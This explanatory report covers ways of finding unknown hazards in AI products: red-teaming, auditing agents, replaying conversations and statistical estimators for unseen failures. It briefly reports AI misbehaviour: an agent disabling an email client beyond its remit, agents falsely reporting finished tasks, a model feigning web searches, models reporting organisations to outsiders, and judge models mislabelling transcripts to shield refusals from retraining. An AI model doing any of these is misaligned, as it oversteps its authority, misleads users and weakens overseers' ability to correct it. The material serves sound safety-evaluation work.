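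One agent was supposed to keep an email confidential but had no tool for deleting it, so it disabled its whole email client without properly checking that the secret was gone. In several cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when they had not. These false reports are another reason to count the alerts that reach the helpers' queue.

Open-ended work can also identify new categories of harm. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) explains that Microsoft's red team explores what new capabilities such as greater persuasiveness make possible, and helps define new kinds of harm and ways to measure them.

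This approach is good at finding surprises because a single example proves that a failure is possible. But *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that finding an input that causes a failure doesn't show how often the failure occurs. Two weeks is also too short to reveal harms that build up slowly, and 20 AI researchers may never try what a 14-year-old would.

Red-teaming instructions matter too. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, then had an AI attacker follow 45 versions of real instructions against five models. In 20,812 usable attempts, attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. Attacks succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). All 45 versions came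 from only five originals, so something else about those originals may explain both differences.

The researchers varied how specifically the instructions described the harm. For harms to people's autonomy, naming only the broad category worked better than naming one specific harm (19.2% against 15.3%). For psychological harm, the specific version did slightly better. These figures count successful attacks rather than different kinds of hazard, so they don't show which wording finds the most hazards. But they show that a short list of findings may reflect the instructions as much as the system. The study assistant's company could give one group of testers a specific worry to investigate and another group only the product.

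Even a list meant as a guide can narrow the search. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), red teamers described defence teams that saw the risk categories early and strengthened the system against them. The red teamers then felt pressure to produce something new instead of testing known weaknesses thoroughly.

### Auditing agents

An auditing agent is an AI model that probes another model in many invented situations. Anthropic released one called Petri in October 2025. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which is a short description of a situation to explore. The agent then invents the users, documents and tools, and holds a long conversation with the model under test. A third model, the judge, scores the transcripts so that people can read the most worrying ones.

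In a first trial of Petri with 111 seed instructions and 14 models, some models tried to report an organisation's wrongdoing to outsiders. Anthropic had seen this behaviour before. Oddly, some models did it even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, as well as measures to make tests harder for models to recognise. Anthropic has since handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, and released a third version that can run tests with a product's real instructions and software.

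Reading transcripts can reveal problems that nobody was looking for. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, noticed that a Claude model acting as judge had mislabelled some transcripts. They then tested judges on 18 transcripts in which a model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, asking only whether the model had followed the instruction. When the prompt said that transcripts labelled "non-compliant" would be used to train such refusals out of future models, five Claude models gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of calls. When the prompt reversed the consequence, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3%.

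The researchers chose transcripts that were likely to provoke this, so the rates don't describe judging in general. But an audit can evidently lose a finding at the last step, so people should read a random sample of transcripts as well as the ones the judge picks out.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests how much auditing agents miss. It uses 56 versions of a model, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit it. An investigating agent gets ten guesses at each model's behaviour.

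With ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. Adding summaries of Petri transcripts lowered this to 30.9%, and the best tool raised it to 58.0%. The Petri summaries increased the number of successful runs from 17 to 41 out of 64 for excessive deference to users, but reduced it from 60 to 37 for a behaviour concerning animal welfare. Sheshadri and colleagues blame the standard seed instructions, which mostly involve high-stakes sabotage.

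The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a stronger one might do better. But it was told that each model had a hidden behaviour, whereas a company auditing a real product doesn't know whether there is one. The study assistant's company should at least write its own seed instructions, for example about a pupil who returns every evening for three weeks.

Other tools search for unexpected triggers. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) introduces SURF, which takes a description of a failure, such as contradicting a user for no reason, and looks for combinations of prompt features that cause it. SURF can find triggers that nobody would guess, but someone must first describe the failure.

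### Replaying real conversations

Real users try things no tester would think of, and a developer can reuse their conversations to test the next model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this.

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply.
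3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the list.
4. Count how often each kind occurs, and treat the result as a forecast.
5. After release, repeat the count on real traffic and compare.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The only significant new misbehaviour they know of in that period was "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator but behaved as if it had done a search. OpenAI found that a replay would have exposed this before release. That result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, and OpenAI ran the check afterwards.

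Replay also makes a test harder to recognise. A model asked to spot tests flagged 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones. The figure was at least 98.9% for every traditional evaluation.

The forecasts were often useful, but some were badly wrong. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, and engineers can reduce those differences. Emotional reliance, the hazard most like the study assistant's, was about three times as common as predicted (32.1 against 10.6).

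The method can't find hazards that need more than one new reply to appear, or uses that people take up only once a better model exists. OpenAI's sample also left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attachments. The method also misses very rare failures, because one that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of a million.

Outsiders can replay conversations from WildChat, a public collection of older conversations. Replaying 100,000 of them per model correctly predicted, 63.9% of the time, which of two models would misbehave less.

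The study assistant's company could replay last month's conversations before each update, if pupils and parents have agreed to it. The replay would have to include the notes in the assistant's memory. Because the old model wrote those notes, the replay wouldn't show which remarks the new model would fail to record. To find that out, the company has to rerun whole series of sessions.

### Reports from outsiders and workshops

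Outsiders find flaws even when nobody asks them to, and a company can make it easy to report them. It needs a public address for reports, rules about what testing it permits, and someone with time to answer. That person reproduces the problem, gets it fixed, adds a test for it and warns anyone else who uses the same model. Yu and colleagues suggest portals that check outsiders' attacks, add them to new versions of a benchmark and credit the people who found them.

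Disclosed flaws were the largest group in Kumar and colleagues' registry of agent incidents, and hardly any involved real harm. But most such reports come from people who look for security holes, and a pupil who enjoys the assistant's encouragement has no reason to report it.

Workshops can reach some of those pupils. The company would describe the product in plain language and ask pupils, parents, teachers and helpers how they use it and what worries them. Only then would it show them its list of hazards. It would turn each answer into a scenario and check whether the list covers it. Pupils should meet separately because they may not want to discuss diets or loneliness in front of their teachers.

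The evidence for this is thin and comes mainly from the hospital studies in which people outside the teams named problems the teams had missed. A workshop also can't reveal a harm that the people affected haven't noticed, such as a slow decline in their writing.

### Two teams and the hazards neither found

Suppose two teams search independently. One finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If those 40 are typical of all the hazards, the second team found 30% of the total. Its 30 hazards are then 30% of the total, which must be 100:

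40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 hazards, which leaves 42 that neither found. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The estimate is rough because the teams had only 12 hazards in common. A standard formula gives a 95% range of about 65 to 130 hazards in all.

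The larger problem is that the teams may think alike. Suppose the product has 150 hazards, but both teams consist of engineers who would only think of the same 60. If one team finds 40 of those 60 and the other independently finds 30, they should have about 20 in common. The formula then gives 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Together the teams have found 50 hazards, so they conclude that 10 remain, when the true number is 100. Their estimate is correct for the hazards engineers would think of, but it leaves out the other 90.

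The error can also go the other way. If one team studies the software and the other studies the helpers' rota, their lists will barely overlap and the estimate will be far too high.

Someone also has to decide when two entries describe the same hazard. The two warfarin teams listed 72 and 61 risks. Counting only the 16 full matches gives an estimate of about 275 risks in total, and adding the 14 partial matches lowers it to about 146. A company that uses this method should report both figures, and treat even the higher one as a minimum if the teams had similar training.

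### Counting the types seen only once

A company with many recorded failures can use how often each type has occurred to estimate the chance that the next failure will be a new type. Suppose the study assistant has failed 200 times, and 20 of those failures are of a type that occurred only once. A failure picked at random from the 200 has a 10% chance of being one of those 20, whose types don't appear among the other 199. The next failure can be compared with the recorded 200 in much the same way, so it has about a 10% chance of being a new type. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953.

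The 10% is a share of failures, not of sessions. If the 200 failures came from 5,000 sessions with at most one failure each, the chance that the next session reveals a new type is 20 in 5,000, or 0.4%.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a limit on this estimate's error that holds for any mixture of common and rare types. With 200 failures, the estimate could be off by up to 36 percentage points at 95% confidence. Reducing that to five points would take about 10,300 failures. The limit allows for the worst case, but a common approximation gives a much narrower range of about 4% to 16%.

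A different formula estimates how many unseen types there are. The ecologist Anne Chao published it in 1984, and Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, describe it as a lower bound on the number of missing species. If 20 types have occurred once and eight have occurred twice, the estimate is

20² / (2 × 8) = 25

If a rare type of failure occurs *m* times on average in a search of this length, the chances that it occurs zero, one or two times are in the proportion 1 to *m* to *m*²/2. The square of the middle number is twice the product of the other two. So if all types were equally rare, the square of the number of types seen once would equal twice the number unseen times the number seen twice. Solving for the number unseen gives the formula. When some types are rarer than others, more go unseen than the formula gives, so 25 is a minimum.

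Together, the two estimates imply that at least 25 unseen types account for about 10% of failures, or at most about 0.4% each on average. That may be reassuring if the unseen types are spelling mistakes, but not if one of them leaves a pupil in danger.

Both estimates depend heavily on the types seen once, which are also the easiest to get wrong. If a grader misread five of those 20 failures, and each actually belongs to a type already seen many times, Chao's estimate drops from 25 to 14.

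### No failures in *n* trials

If a test finds no failures in *n* independent trials, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n* when *p* is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

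Zero failures in 3,000 trials therefore means the failure rate is at most about one in 1,000. If the 20,000 pupils hold a million sessions a year, as many as 1,000 of them could still go wrong.

The bound applies only to cases like the ones tested, so 3,000 sessions with an empty memory give no bound for later sessions. Running one script 3,000 times gives a bound only for that script's exact wording. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model write 25 versions of harmful requests and found that small changes in wording changed the chance of a harmful answer. Combining results from many different requests gave them much better estimates of the risk from new requests.

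The rule also assumes that someone would notice a single failure. OpenAI was more cautious when it searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. It assumed that its search would reliably detect a new type only after ten occurrences, and allowed for up to ten new types at once. Under those assumptions, finding none supports an upper limit of about 0.003% on how often each type occurs. The rule of three would have given a limit nearly seven times lower.

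### From species to software and AI agents

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these estimates from ecology to software testing. In fuzzing, testers run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Böhme treated each input as a sample and each new behaviour, such as a new kind of crash, as a species. The chance that the next input reveals a new species measures the risk that remains when testing stops. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) shows how to extend the estimate to predict what a given number of further tests would find, which helps a tester decide whether they are worth running.

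Böhme notes a difficulty with tools that choose each input based on what earlier inputs revealed, because their later discoveries then depend on earlier ones. Red teamers create the same dependence when they find a weakness and try ten variations of it. A company should therefore apply Good-Turing to a random sample of real conversations rather than to a red team's findings.

Researchers have begun to use the approach on language models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* applies it to facts in training data. The use closest to safety testing is in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026), which studied 5,001 real sessions with coding agents. A language model described the failures, and software grouped the descriptions into 538 types.

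A common mistake is to recalculate an ordinary 95% bound after every session and stop as soon as it looks good. A developer who does this will stop too early more than 5% of the time. Li and colleagues avoid this with an imaginary gambler who bets, before each session, that the session won't reveal a new type of failure.

In a simplified version with a limit of 10%, the gambler's money grows by 10% after a session that finds nothing new and shrinks by 90% after a session that finds a new type. If the chance of a new type is exactly 10%, the game is fair, and if the chance is higher, the gambler loses on average. Either way, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most one in 20. The developer can therefore check after every session and stop once the money reaches that level. With no new types, that takes 32 sessions, close to the 30 that the rule of three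 requires.

With real agents, the full method needed far more sessions, 3,045 on average, to show that the chance of a new type in the next session was below 10%. When a language model did most of the labelling, people had to check only 896 labels, but the method needed 8,943 sessions. These figures come from repeated samples of the same dataset, which let the researchers check that the bound was right. The results show that the method works when future sessions resemble past ones. Li and colleagues can also correct for a difference between testing and real use, but only if the developer knows how large it is.

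A 10% chance of something new is weak assurance for 3,000 sessions of work. The result also depends on how finely the developer divides failures into types, and a deleted database counts the same as a badly named file. Li and colleagues acknowledge that if the harm from a failure has no upper limit, no sampling method can limit the expected harm from failures too rare to detect.

### How a road-vehicle standard handles unknown hazards

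Car makers face the same problem with automated driving. ISO 21448 (2022), an international standard for road vehicles, covers harm that cars cause when nothing in them has broken, for example when a car brakes hard because its camera detects a pedestrian where there is only a shadow. The standard sorts situations into four areas.

| Area | Example on the road | Example for the study assistant in June |
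|---|---|---|
| Known and safe | Following a car on a dry motorway | A maths question in a new session |
| Known and unsafe | Low sun blinds the camera | An evening alert when no helper is on duty |
| Unknown and unsafe | A mix of rain, glare and road markings that nobody has considered | The memory drops a remark about skipping lunch |
| Unknown and safe | An odd junction that the car handles well | An unforeseen use that does no harm |

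The developer aims to shrink both the known and unknown unsafe areas. For known unsafe situations, they test the car and then improve it or restrict where it can drive. The developer can't prove that no unknown ones exist, so the safety argument is about how much risk remains.

The process starts with an acceptance criterion, which is a tolerable rate of harm, often based on accident records for human drivers. The developer converts this into a validation target, such as a number of hours of driving without a dangerous mistake. Long drives on ordinary roads and randomised simulations provide the hours needed to meet the target. They also expose new unsafe situations, which the developer adds to the list of known ones and deals with. After release, the developer keeps monitoring the cars and reopens the safety argument if a new hazard appears.

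Suppose needless braking may cause at most one injury in 10 million hours, and one needless braking in 100 injures someone. The car may then brake needlessly at most once in 100,000 hours. By the rule of three, 300,000 hours without a needless braking would support that claim with 95% confidence. The unknown unsafe area would be "small enough" because drivers rarely run into it, even if it contains thousands of different situations.

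The argument depends on the test drives resembling real driving and on the figure of one injury in 100, which is itself an estimate. After a software update, the developer must also justify counting hours driven on the old version.

Model updates are the biggest obstacle for the study assistant. If each of the 20,000 pupils holds 15 sessions a month, the company needs a month to observe 300,000 sessions with one version, and by then the developer has replaced the model. The company could replay those sessions on the new version before releasing it, but it would count only failures that show up in a replay and that its graders can recognise.
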